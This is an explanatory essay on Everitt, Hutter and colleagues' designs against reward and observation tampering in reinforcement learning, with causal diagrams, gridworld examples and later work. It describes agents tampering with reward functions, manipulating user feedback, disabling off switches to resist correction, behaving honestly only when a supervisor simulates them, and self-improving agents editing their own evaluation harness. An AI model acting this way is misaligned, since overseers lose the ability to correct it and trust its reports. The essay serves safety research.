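# Agent designs meant to remove the incentive to tamper with observations and reward functions: the proposals of Everitt, Hutter and colleagues

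## What reward tampering is and how to check a design for the incentive

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent chooses actions to collect as much as possible of a numerical signal, the reward. At each time step the agent takes an action, which changes the state of its environment, and receives a reward. The usual mathematical model of this process is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A standard agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards.

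A designer who uses reward to get a task done has to build an agent that is good at maximising reward and a reward process that rewards the agent when the task goes well. The reward process typically contains an implemented reward function (implemented RF), which is the physical program that turns information about the world into the reward the agent receives. It also contains the sensors that feed this program and, often, a channel through which a user can correct it. All of these are part of the world in which the agent acts, so a capable agent may be able to influence them. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) define reward tampering as inappropriate influence by the agent on the reward process itself, and they look for designs in which the agent gains nothing from such influence.

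Everitt and colleagues distinguish the observed reward from the intended reward, dropping the assumption in textbook treatments of MDPs that whoever maximises the reward also completes the task. The observed reward at time $t$, $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$, is what the agent receives from the reward process. The intended reward, $R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta^R_*)$, is what the agent would receive from the intended reward function, which encourages the task the designer wants done. Here $S_t$ is the state and $\Theta^R$ stands for the parameters that determine a reward function. The implemented parameters carry a time index because they can change during the agent's life, while the intended parameters are fixed.

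### Two kinds of tampering, and gaming

Suppose an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer, works out how to write its own update, and replaces its reward code with a version that always gives the maximum reward. This is reward function (RF) tampering. Everitt and colleagues define it precisely by starting from the conditions under which the user hopes the implemented RF will come to match the intended one. Typically, these include that the agent doesn't interfere with the source code or the feedback that trains the RF. An agent tampers when it influences the implemented RF by making one of these conditions fail. Manipulating the person who gives the feedback therefore counts as tampering, even if the agent changes no code.

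Suppose a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination without going there, and then stops driving. The reward function still works as its programmer wrote it, but its input is a false position. This is RF-input tampering, or observation tampering, in which the agent changes the relationship between the task-relevant features of the world and the observations that the reward function uses, beyond the range the designer intended. The definition includes a range because some variation is harmless, such as when a robot turns its head and changes what its camera shows. It refers to task-relevant features because an agent can tamper with observations even while its sensors work correctly. If a robot holds a photograph in front of its camera, the camera accurately shows the photograph, but the image no longer reflects the state of the task.

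Both kinds of tampering differ from gaming a badly specified reward. Imagine a car whose reward function rewards early arrival and doesn't account for speed limits. If the car speeds, it gets reward the designer never meant to give, but its sensors are accurate and its code is unchanged. The fault is in the reward function the designer wrote. Terms such as "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" cover unintended reward from any cause, while "tampering" is narrower. Everitt and colleagues initially exclude gaming from reward tampering, but later class RF-input tampering as a special kind of gaming, in which a corrupted input causes the reward function to give unintended reward. Even so, a designer can prevent every form of tampering and still have a reward function that rewards the wrong thing.

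### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

The tampering paper's running example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. In the plain version, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

A second version makes RF tampering possible. It adds a tile for the user and two tiles that hold reward parameters, one for diamonds and one for rocks. The observed reward becomes

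$$R_t = \Theta^R_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^R_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each parameter flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its tile. The implemented reward function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. Visiting the user corrects this by setting both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The designer's conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles. An optimal standard agent breaks these conditions, sets both parameters to +1, and then gathers both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0.

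A third version illustrates RF-input tampering. The agent observes only the four tiles to its upper right, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest observation of the goal area. Two special tiles add a fake diamond or a fake rock to the observation. The fakes stay in view as the agent moves, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Trying to add a fifth removes them all. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

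### Causal influence diagrams

In a grid this small, one can find the bad plan by inspection. For larger systems, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which graph the causes and effects in a decision problem. The nodes are random variables, and the arrows never form a loop. Square nodes are the agent's decisions. Diamond nodes are utilities, and the agent maximises their expected sum; in reinforcement learning, they are the rewards. Round nodes are all the other variables. A solid arrow into a round or diamond node stands for causal influence. A dotted arrow into a square node is an information link, which means the agent knows the value of the first node when it makes the decision. Without such a link, the agent has to decide without observing that variable.

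In a diagram of an ordinary MDP with three time steps, the states $S_1, S_2, S_3$ are circles, the actions $A_1, A_2$ are squares, and the rewards $R_1, R_2, R_3$ are diamonds. Arrows run from $S_1$ and $A_1$ to $S_2$, from $S_2$ and $A_2$ to $S_3$, and from each state to its reward. Dotted links run from $S_1$ to $A_1$ and from $S_2$ to $A_2$. Every path from $A_1$ to a reward passes through a state, so the agent can earn more only by changing the world, as the designer intends.

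If the reward function is modifiable, each reward gains a second parent, the reward function implemented at that time, and the agent's action can affect the next implemented reward function. This creates the path $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$, which does not pass through the state of the world.

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Tampering with the reward function can meet both conditions, so a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function (Claim 1 of the paper). One exception is a function that already gives the maximum reward in every state, because tampering cannot raise the reward further.

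In the model of tampering with the reward function's inputs (RF-inputs), the reward depends on an observation $O_t$ instead of the state, and the observation depends on the state and a variable $\Theta^O_t$ that describes how the state appears in it. The agent can influence its reward through the path $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, so a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its RF-inputs (Claim 6). This incentive is weaker if the agent and the reward function share the same observations, because blinding the reward function also blinds the agent, which may need the information to act well. If they use separate sensors, the agent can tamper with the reward function's observations without losing its own.

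When a diagram contains user feedback, it also helps to check whether every route from a variable to the rewards passes through the agent's own later actions. If so, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative about something else, and the agent therefore gains nothing by corrupting it.

These claims concern whether an agent would benefit from tampering if it were able to, not what agents can currently do. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, but that judgement was about the systems of that year and should not be assumed to hold for later ones.

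### The formal test

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, formalize the fairly loose phrase "instrumental goal" as the instrumental control incentive, for problems with a single decision $D$. They add to the diagram a function for every node except the decision, and a probability distribution for the background randomness, so that "what would have happened if" questions have definite answers.

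Let $X_d$ be the value that a variable $X$ would take if the decision were $d$. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the total utility if $X$ took that value while the decision itself, and everything it affects by other routes, stayed as the agent's policy has it. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for all optimal policies $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa^D],$$

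where $pa^D$ is what the agent observes before deciding. The published definition leaves open how to choose $d$. An earlier preprint, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, spells it out: the inequality has to hold for some alternative decision $d$, in some observed situation that has positive probability. Put informally, if the agent could choose its influence on $X$ separately from everything else its decision does, would the choice matter?

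The definition excludes things the agent would benefit from controlling but cannot influence. Carey and colleagues note that a chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but if no move can cause the resignation, the program has no control incentive on it.

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node, $D \to X \to U$, with any number of nodes in between.

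The "only if" half is soundness. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect utility. In the first case, $X_d$ equals $X$, so substituting it changes nothing. In the second case, $X$ may change but utility does not. The two expectations are therefore equal for any values of the model's parameters.

The proof of completeness constructs a model for any diagram with such a path. In this model, every variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. Utility then equals the decision, which can be 0 or 1. The only optimal policy chooses 1 and gets utility 1, but if $X$ is set as it would be under the decision 0, utility drops to 0. So every diagram with the path has at least one compatible model in which the incentive exists, and no test based only on the arrows could rule out the incentive for more variables without sometimes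 being wrong.

### A recommender, with numbers

*Agent Incentives* applies the test to a system that selects posts for a social media user and maximises clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user's interests, not to manipulate the user into clicking more predictably. The paper analyses this example using only the diagram; the click probabilities below are invented for illustration. Assume the user starts calm, and that a polarising post agitates them but a neutral one does not.

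| | Neutral post | Polarising post |
|---|---|---|
| Calm user | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Agitated user | 0.45 | 0.50 |

A neutral post leaves the user calm and gets a click with probability 0.30. A polarising post agitates the user and gets a click with probability 0.50, so the optimal policy is to polarise. If the user saw the polarising post but kept the opinion they would have had after a neutral post, they would be calm and the click probability would fall to 0.25. Because this differs from 0.50, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. With a calm user, the polarising post does 0.05 worse than the neutral one, so its whole advantage comes from agitating the user.

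*Agent Incentives* proposes changing the objective to predicted clicks. A separately trained model predicts how likely the original user, before any influence, is to click a post. The polarising post now scores 0.25 and the neutral one 0.30. Posts still affect opinions, but no arrow leads from the influenced opinions to the utility, so the system no longer has an incentive to influence them. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it continues to deliver content that people like.

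The result then depends on the prediction model. If its training data came from users whom earlier posts had already agitated, it would predict something like 0.45 and 0.50, and the system would again choose the polarising post, with no visible path through opinion. Carey and colleagues suggest a model that treats posts as independent, or one trained on data from users who were each shown only one post. They also warn more generally that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it.

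A related technique, the path-specific objective, leaves out a decision's unwanted effects by crediting the agent only with effects that travel along permitted paths. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) mentions this use of the graphical analysis and cites 2022 work on such objectives by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues. For the recommender above, the polarising post would score 0.25, as if the user had stayed calm.

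### What the test cannot show

A designer can use a diagram to rule out an incentive but not to establish that one is present, because a path only makes an incentive possible. If agitation had no effect on clicking in the table above, the diagram would look the same, but the incentive would be zero. This is why Claims 1 and 6 contain the word "may".

Another limitation is that the theorem is proved only for diagrams with one decision, while the tampering analysis uses diagrams in which the agent acts repeatedly. This gap looks smaller for soundness, which is what a designer needs to clear a design, than for completeness. One can fix the policies for all later decisions and treat those decisions as ordinary chance nodes, as Everitt and colleagues mention in *Agent Incentives*, and the argument that influence needs a path still holds. Completeness is harder to extend, because a construction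 that fixes the later policies arbitrarily may not fit an agent that will choose them optimally.

The test is reliable only if the arrows are correct. Omitting an arrow, such as one from the agent's network access to the machine that runs the reward code, can make a dangerous design look safe. *Agent Incentives* describes this as a weakness of causal models, partly offset because many arrows follow from the designer's own choices. The diagrams are also poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time, and they do not show how strong an incentive is.

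The definition also excludes side effects. If we changed one of the example's invented numbers, so that a calm user clicks polarising posts with probability 0.35, the redesigned recommender would show polarising posts and agitate people. It would have no incentive to agitate them, but the lack of an incentive would not make the user any better off.

### Do trained systems pursue reward at all?

The analysis above assumes that the agent maximises reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes that training on reward produces such agents. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In his example, such an agent would rather get the reward for eating pizza without the pizza than eat pizza without the reward. He argues that reward shapes the computations inside a network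 during training, but that the trained network will not necessarily seek reward for its own sake. If he is right, an agent might not tamper even when the diagram shows an incentive to do so.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay's objection to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly in response to the rewards it receives and don't plan with a learned model of the world. According to a forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The standard agent in the tampering paper is a clear example, because it is built to target reward. In the pseudo-code, it predicts the reward that would follow from each possible policy and picks the policy with the highest expected sum.

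Everitt and colleagues restrict their analysis to outer alignment, the question of whether the objective used in training is a good one. They leave aside inner alignment, the question of whether the trained model adopts that objective. This seems the right way to read their results, because a diagram without a tampering path shows that the objective gives no incentive to tamper, but not what a particular trained network will pursue.

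Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas an instrumental control incentive concerns optimal policies. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. They prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, a path from the decision through the outcome to utility. But the criterion applies to the agent's own utility in its own model of the world, and training may have left the agent with a utility that differs from the reward the designer wrote down.

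Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must collect a coin that is normally at the right-hand end of the level. A diagram drawn from the reward would show a path through getting the coin. Yet when researchers put the coin in front of an agent trained only on normal levels, it still carried on to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin did not change its behaviour, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course.

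The behavioural test also has problems with less tidy systems. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues consider two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the substance, or the added sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Under the second explanation, the teaching may still have been intentional. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

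## Judging future outcomes by the present reward function

A standard agent can gain from changing its reward function because each future reward comes from whatever function is in force at that time. Current-RF optimization removes this gain. At time $k$, the agent takes its present reward parameters $\Theta^R_k$, uses a predictive model to simulate the states that would follow from each plan, scores every simulated state with $R(\cdot;\Theta^R_k)$, and adds up the scores. It then takes the first action of the best plan. At the next time step it repeats the procedure with the function in force then. The quantity it maximises changes from

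$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^R_t) \quad\text{to}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^R_k),$$

where $m$ is the last time step.

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a standard agent flips the diamond parameter and delivers all the rocks and diamonds. A current-RF agent scores the same plan with the initial function, which gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond, so it gains nothing by flipping the parameter. It also can't change the function it scores with, because that function is already in place when it acts.

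The design needs a model that predicts states and a reward function that the agent can query about states that haven't occurred. An agent that only receives a reward signal would have to learn both.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Everitt and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber as possibly the first to encounter the problem, when he designed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own source code. It rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful according to its present utility function, which here plays the role of a reward function. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued more generally that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, because a future self with other goals would pursue the present ones poorly. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, and separately Daniel Dewey, discussed agents of this kind in 2011. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011),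 Hibbard proved a version of Omohundro's argument, showing that an agent never changes its utility function if it modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases value as measured by that present function.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three agents that can modify themselves. One of its examples is a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it type a command to make its utility function return 1 in every situation.

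- The "hedonistic" agent scores the future with its future utility function. It types the command, which guarantees the highest possible value.
- The "ignorant" agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now. It predicts the same games with or without the command, so it is indifferent and may type it by accident.
- The "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that its later self would stop trying to win. By the present function this is a loss, so it doesn't type the command.

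The theorem about realistic agents is stronger than Hibbard's. He showed that some optimal policy does not self-modify, which is also true of ignorant agents. Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications. They concluded that self-modification is safe only for realistic agents. But they measured performance by the agent's initial utility function, and so assumed that the designer had got that function right. Without this assumption, the ignorant agent looks much better.

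### Time-inconsistency and two ways to plan

The objective of a current-RF agent can change from one step to the next. If a user corrects the reward function halfway through, the agent may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then remove them to make room for diamonds. An agent that undoes its own earlier work in this way is called time-inconsistent. The agent at each time step can be treated as a separate player, with agent 1 choosing $A_1$ to suit $\Theta^R_1$ and agent 2 choosing $A_2$ to suit $\Theta^R_2$. A designer then has to decide whether agent 1 should take agent 2's different objective into account.

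A TI-considering agent does so. Its pseudo-code (Algorithm 2 in the tampering paper) works backwards from the last decision. For each state $s_k$, reward parameter $\theta^R_k$ and action $a_k$, it computes

$$Q^*(s_k,\theta^R_k,a_k)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=k+1}^{m} R(S_i;\theta^R_k)\,\Big|\,s_k,\theta^R_k,a_k,\pi^*_{k+1:m}\Big],$$

where $\pi^*_{k+1:m}$ are the policies it has already worked out for the later steps. Those policies respond to the reward function in force at each later step, but the sum judges their results by the function in force at step $k$. The agent picks the action with the highest $Q^*$, moves back one step and repeats until it reaches the present.

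A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will control all its future actions and always pursue its current objective. This assumption may be false, since a later correction will change what the agent does, but the agent ignores this when planning. In the pseudo-code (Algorithm 3), it computes $V^\pi=\mathbb{E}[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(S_i;\theta^R_t)\mid s_t,\pi]$ for each policy $\pi$, picks the best policy and takes its first action. It doesn't need to predict future reward parameters. The idea comes from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 work on agents that don't resist interruption.

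The two planners choose differently when the agent considers walking over the user's tile. The TI-considering agent predicts that the correction will make it deliver the diamond and leave the rocks. Under the current reward function, that is worth −1 per step, compared with +2 for delivering both rocks uncorrected, so it avoids the user. The TI-ignoring agent predicts that it will deliver two rocks on either route, so it takes the shorter one.

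### The assumptions behind the claims

Everitt and colleagues claim that the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its implemented reward function is to preserve it (Claim 2). The relevant path is $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3$, where $R^1_3$ is the reward at step 3 as agent 1 scores it. Preserving the function allows changes to its code, as long as every policy optimal under the new function is also optimal under the old one. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the implemented reward function (Claim 3), because its diagram has no path from a future reward function to the rewards the agent is maximising.

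Claim 2 requires three assumptions, and Claim 3 requires the first and third.

The reward function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read the agent's code, the agent may rewrite its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.

The reward function must also be uninformative, meaning that once the agent knows the present state and action, the reward functions so far don't help it predict the next state. Otherwise, a TI-considering agent may alter its reward function because the user's reaction would reveal something useful. A TI-ignoring agent avoids this problem if it plans on the assumption that it won't observe future reward functions.

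Finally, the reward function must be state-based, so that the reward for a future step depends on the state at that step and not on the reward parameters at that step. If a learned function gave a bonus whenever the rock parameter was +1, an agent maximising today's function would have a reason to set that parameter to +1. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, warn that learned reward functions in particular may reward self-modification.

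These conditions will often hold only partly. A company that publishes its reward code, for example, has given up some privacy. Everitt and colleagues recommend judging case by case how far each condition fails and what the consequences would be.

### The three agents in the gridworld

The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. The table assumes that the goal area has room for all three objects, and that each agent delivers every object it wants and leaves the others outside. It shows the reward per step after the agent has finished.

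| Agent | Final parameters (diamond, rock) | Objects delivered | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1, +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | −1, +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | +1, −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |

The TI-considering agent does worse on the intended reward function than the agent that tampers, because it has protected a reward function that was wrong.

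The TI-ignoring agent's good result depends on the layout. The user stands directly below the starting tile, with a wall to the agent's right, so the agent gets its correction by setting off towards the rocks. It has no reason to seek the correction, so if the user stood a few tiles off the route, it would deliver both rocks and earn −2, as the TI-considering agent does. It also has no reason to seek or avoid the parameter tiles, and would step on one that lay in its way.

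### Choosing between them

The choice between a TI-considering and a TI-ignoring agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. A TI-considering agent will take care not to damage its own reward function, but it will resist correction. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that it may also turn itself into an agent that no longer learns its utility function or no longer explores, if learning or exploring lowers expected utility by its current measure. A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but may damage itself through indifference. Designers seldom get a reward function right on the first try, so the TI-ignoring agent seems the better default, with outside safeguards against accidents.

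A designer who uses a standard learning algorithm may make this choice without noticing. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what agents learn when something, such as a supervisor, can replace the action their policy chose. Q-learning and SARSA both estimate how much reward will follow from each action. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the best available action will come next. SARSA uses the actual next action, but "next action" is ambiguous when a supervisor can replace it, so the paper distinguishes two versions. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy chose, and Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was carried out.

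Langlois and Everitt proved that, with enough exploration, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values that would be correct if nobody ever intervened. Empirical Sarsa, when it converges, accounts for future interventions but ignores any that affect the current action. People had attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is on-policy, meaning that it learns about the policy it is following, or off-policy, like Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, so this explanation fails.

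They then trained agents in two small gridworlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, although Virtual Sarsa's training was unstable and individual runs fluctuated between leaving the switch and disabling it. Empirical Sarsa avoided the whisky but disabled the switch, as did an evolution strategy, which searches directly for policies with high total reward. This is the same trade-off between correction and accidents. A designer can avoid it here by treating the random moves as part of the environment. Q-learning then learns to avoid the whisky and still leaves the switch alone.

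Another of their experiments gives a reason to favor agents that ignore oversight. The agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and the reward had a flaw it could exploit in either. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy and aborted the run if the policy exploited the flaw. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, and the supervisor consistently caught them. The evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning earned far less reward than the evolution strategy, but its failures made the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

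Q-learning agents are still not current-RF agents. They may ignore changes to their future behaviour, but they train on whatever reward they receive, including reward from a reward function they have altered.

### A version for deep reinforcement learning

Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the next steps were to turn their design principles into practical, scalable algorithms and to test these where tampering is possible. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) takes both steps for current-RF optimization. Its method, MCVL, adds a check to a standard deep learning algorithm that stores its experiences in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it. Each experience, or transition, records a state, an action, the reward received and the next state. MCVL treats every new transition as a proposed change to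 the agent and decides whether to add it to the buffer.

The agent keeps a reward model $R_\psi$, which predicts the reward for an action in a state, and a value function $Q_\theta$, which estimates the total reward to come. If the reward it receives is close to the model's prediction, it accepts the transition without further checks. Otherwise it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without. It then runs both resulting policies for $n$ steps from the same starting states. The score of a run is the total reward that $R_\psi$ predicts for those steps, plus the estimate by $Q_\theta$ of the reward after them. Rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per step, and both networks stay frozen at their present values during scoring. If training on the transition lowers the average score, the agent discards it and restarts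 the episode. The agent thus uses its present reward model to judge the behaviour that learning from an experience would produce, much as a TI-considering planner judges future outcomes by its present reward function. But MCVL filters the agent's training data rather than its actions, so an exploring agent can still press a tampering switch, though it doesn't learn to press it again.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if each score is within $\epsilon$ of the true expected return, MCVL rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$ and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$. When the rollouts reproduce the true dynamics, $\epsilon$ is at most $\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\epsilon_R+\gamma^n\epsilon_Q$, where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and value function. With their usual gridworld settings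 ($\gamma=0.95$, $n=30$), this bound is about $15.7\,\epsilon_R+0.21\,\epsilon_Q$, so the guarantee depends mostly on the accuracy of the reward model. The guarantee limits the harm from a single transition but not from a long series of them.

They tested MCVL in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. One gridworld was a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. In the robot tasks, an arm could collect a bonus of 50 by holding still in a particular spot, and two walking robots could trigger faulty sensors that inflated their reward. The agents first trained on data without tampering. The gridworld data came from a version with no opportunity to tamper, and the robot data came from random movements, which rarely trigger the bonus.

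Across ten runs per task, the ordinary algorithms learned to exploit the flaws, while MCVL performed about as well as an "oracle" agent trained on the true reward. In a variant of one gridworld where an unexpected bonus did not conflict with the task, MCVL admitted every transition, including those with the bonus, and learned the best policy. A simpler rule that discarded every surprising reward did worse because it also discarded useful experience.

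The most informative comparison is with an agent that skips the check, freezes its reward model after the initial training and learns only from that model's predictions. This is close to plain current-RF optimization with a fixed function. The agent matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in a gridworld where it loses reward for crossing a certain cell only if a supervisor is present, although the true objective always penalises crossing it. In nine of ten runs it did worse than the worst oracle run, while MCVL matched the oracle. In the remaining task, a tomato-watering world where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, MCVL had the advantage of a transition model that tracked the real tomatoes, so the comparison is not fair. Much of the benefit in these tests therefore comes from keeping a good reward model fixed, and the check matters where that model has errors.

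Opryshko and colleagues also considered a common alternative, which is to penalise an agent for straying from a known safe policy. They checked whether any penalty weight would rank the oracle's policy above both the safe policy and the exploiting one. In rocks and diamonds, no weight did so in any run or under any of the four versions they tried, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the oracle's improvement on the safe policy.

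MCVL has clear limits:

- Without the initial training on clean data, it did no better than the ordinary algorithm.
- Increasing the number of supervisors in one gridworld from one to ten, a purely visual change, made its detection less reliable.
- In rocks and diamonds, the agent could not move a rock out of the goal area again, so comparisons that began after a rock was in place always came out the same. The researchers had to start the comparisons from the beginning of the episode.
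- Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.
- Only one gridworld tested scoring with a learned model of the environment. The others used the true dynamics or, for the tomatoes, a model that the researchers supplied.

This work answers the 2021 call with a working algorithm tested on small networks, but it tests only half of the trade-off. In its version of rocks and diamonds, the agent starts with the right reward function, so no user needs to correct it. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial evaluator can entrench bad preferences. If a designer corrected a faulty reward function, the new rewards would be unexpected, and MCVL might well reject the experience that carried the correction.

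Some systems already edit the code that runs and evaluates them. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model to audit published runs of five AI systems, four of them self-improving. The auditor flagged edits that compromised the integrity of the process in all five, and some of these edits persisted from early iterations into the final agent. The counts are rough because the auditor misses some tampering and flags some harmless edits, but such systems need some check on changes to their own evaluation.

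### The easy and the hard wireheading problem

"Wireheading" is an older name for tampering with one's own reward. The researcher Abram Demski distinguished an easy and a hard version of the problem. Some readers of the tampering paper objected that current-RF optimization solves only the easy one, and that the idea was already at least a decade old. Everitt agreed that the solutions were not new, and said the paper was meant to gather scattered proposals and identify which problem each one solves. He matched the easy problem to tampering with the reward function and the hard problem to tampering with the feedback that trains it. (The 2021 paper counts both as RF tampering.) He added that tampering with the reward function's inputs fits neither category.

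Another reader worried that the model too neatly labels the actions that affect the agent's goals, when in reality those actions are a messy subset of everything the agent can do. Everitt replied that the labels are only for the analyst, and that the agent only needs to be able to query its current reward function.

That reply seems right for the easy problem, but the objection is partly right for the hard one. By Claim 3, a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to corrupt the feedback that will change its reward function. But this is because it leaves future feedback out of its plans, so it also has no reason to ask for feedback or to avoid irreversible actions it would regret after a later correction. A TI-considering agent takes future feedback into account when it plans, but it tries to prevent that feedback.

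## Learning the intended reward function without letting the agent steer the learning

An agent could expect its reward function to improve and plan for the improvement, instead of resisting corrections or leaving them out of its plans. Designers often train reward functions on human feedback because good ones are hard to write by hand. But if the agent acts while it learns, its actions can change the feedback people give. It may gain from feedback tampering, which means steering people towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

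Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning (2016) was an early attempt at the problem. Another idea is decoupled feedback, in which people judge hypothetical behaviour instead of what the agent has just done.

### Rigging an answer and inverting it

Suppose a user wants either only rocks or only diamonds, with even odds, and the agent has time to gather 10 rocks or 2 diamonds. It scores a point for each object of the kind it has learned to want. It can ask the user honestly, make the answer come out as "rocks" regardless, or reverse whatever the user says. (The numbers are invented.)

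| What the agent does | Chance of learning "rocks" | Expected score by the learned function | Expected score by what the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks honestly | 1/2 | 6 | 6 |
| Rigs the answer | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Inverts the answer | 1/2 | 6 | 0 |

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that separate these cases. A learning process gives each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h)$, where $h$ is the complete history of the agent's actions and observations. The process is unriggable if, from any point in the history, the expected reward function at the end is the same for every policy. It is uninfluenceable if the environment $\mu$ alone fixes the probability of each reward function, so that the history matters only as evidence about $\mu$:

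$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't hold. If the agent can manipulate the process in the table only by inverting, the process is unriggable, because the odds of learning "rocks" stay even. It is still influenceable, because the agent learns a different reward function from the same user when it inverts than when it asks honestly.

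The agent in the table is indifferent between honesty and inversion, but an agent can also have a reason to invert. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each function still has a probability of one half after the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

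In their 2021 tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues call a process uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable, and a designer who tested only for it would miss inversion. The paper's designs seem unaffected, since Armstrong and colleagues count the two in its 2019 version as uninfluenceable in the strict sense.

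Even the strict property does not guarantee good behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible environments, with the same optimal behaviour. The result applies to the process that leads the chess agent to lose on purpose. So the reward function must depend on the right facts, and those facts must be beyond the agent's control.

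### What agents do when they can steer

Armstrong and colleagues tested these properties in a small gridworld where a child chooses a career. Reaching a pile of money gives a reward of 10 under the "banker" reward function, and reaching a stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under the "doctor" function. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The first parent the agent asks determines which function it has. If it asks nobody, each function keeps a probability of one half.

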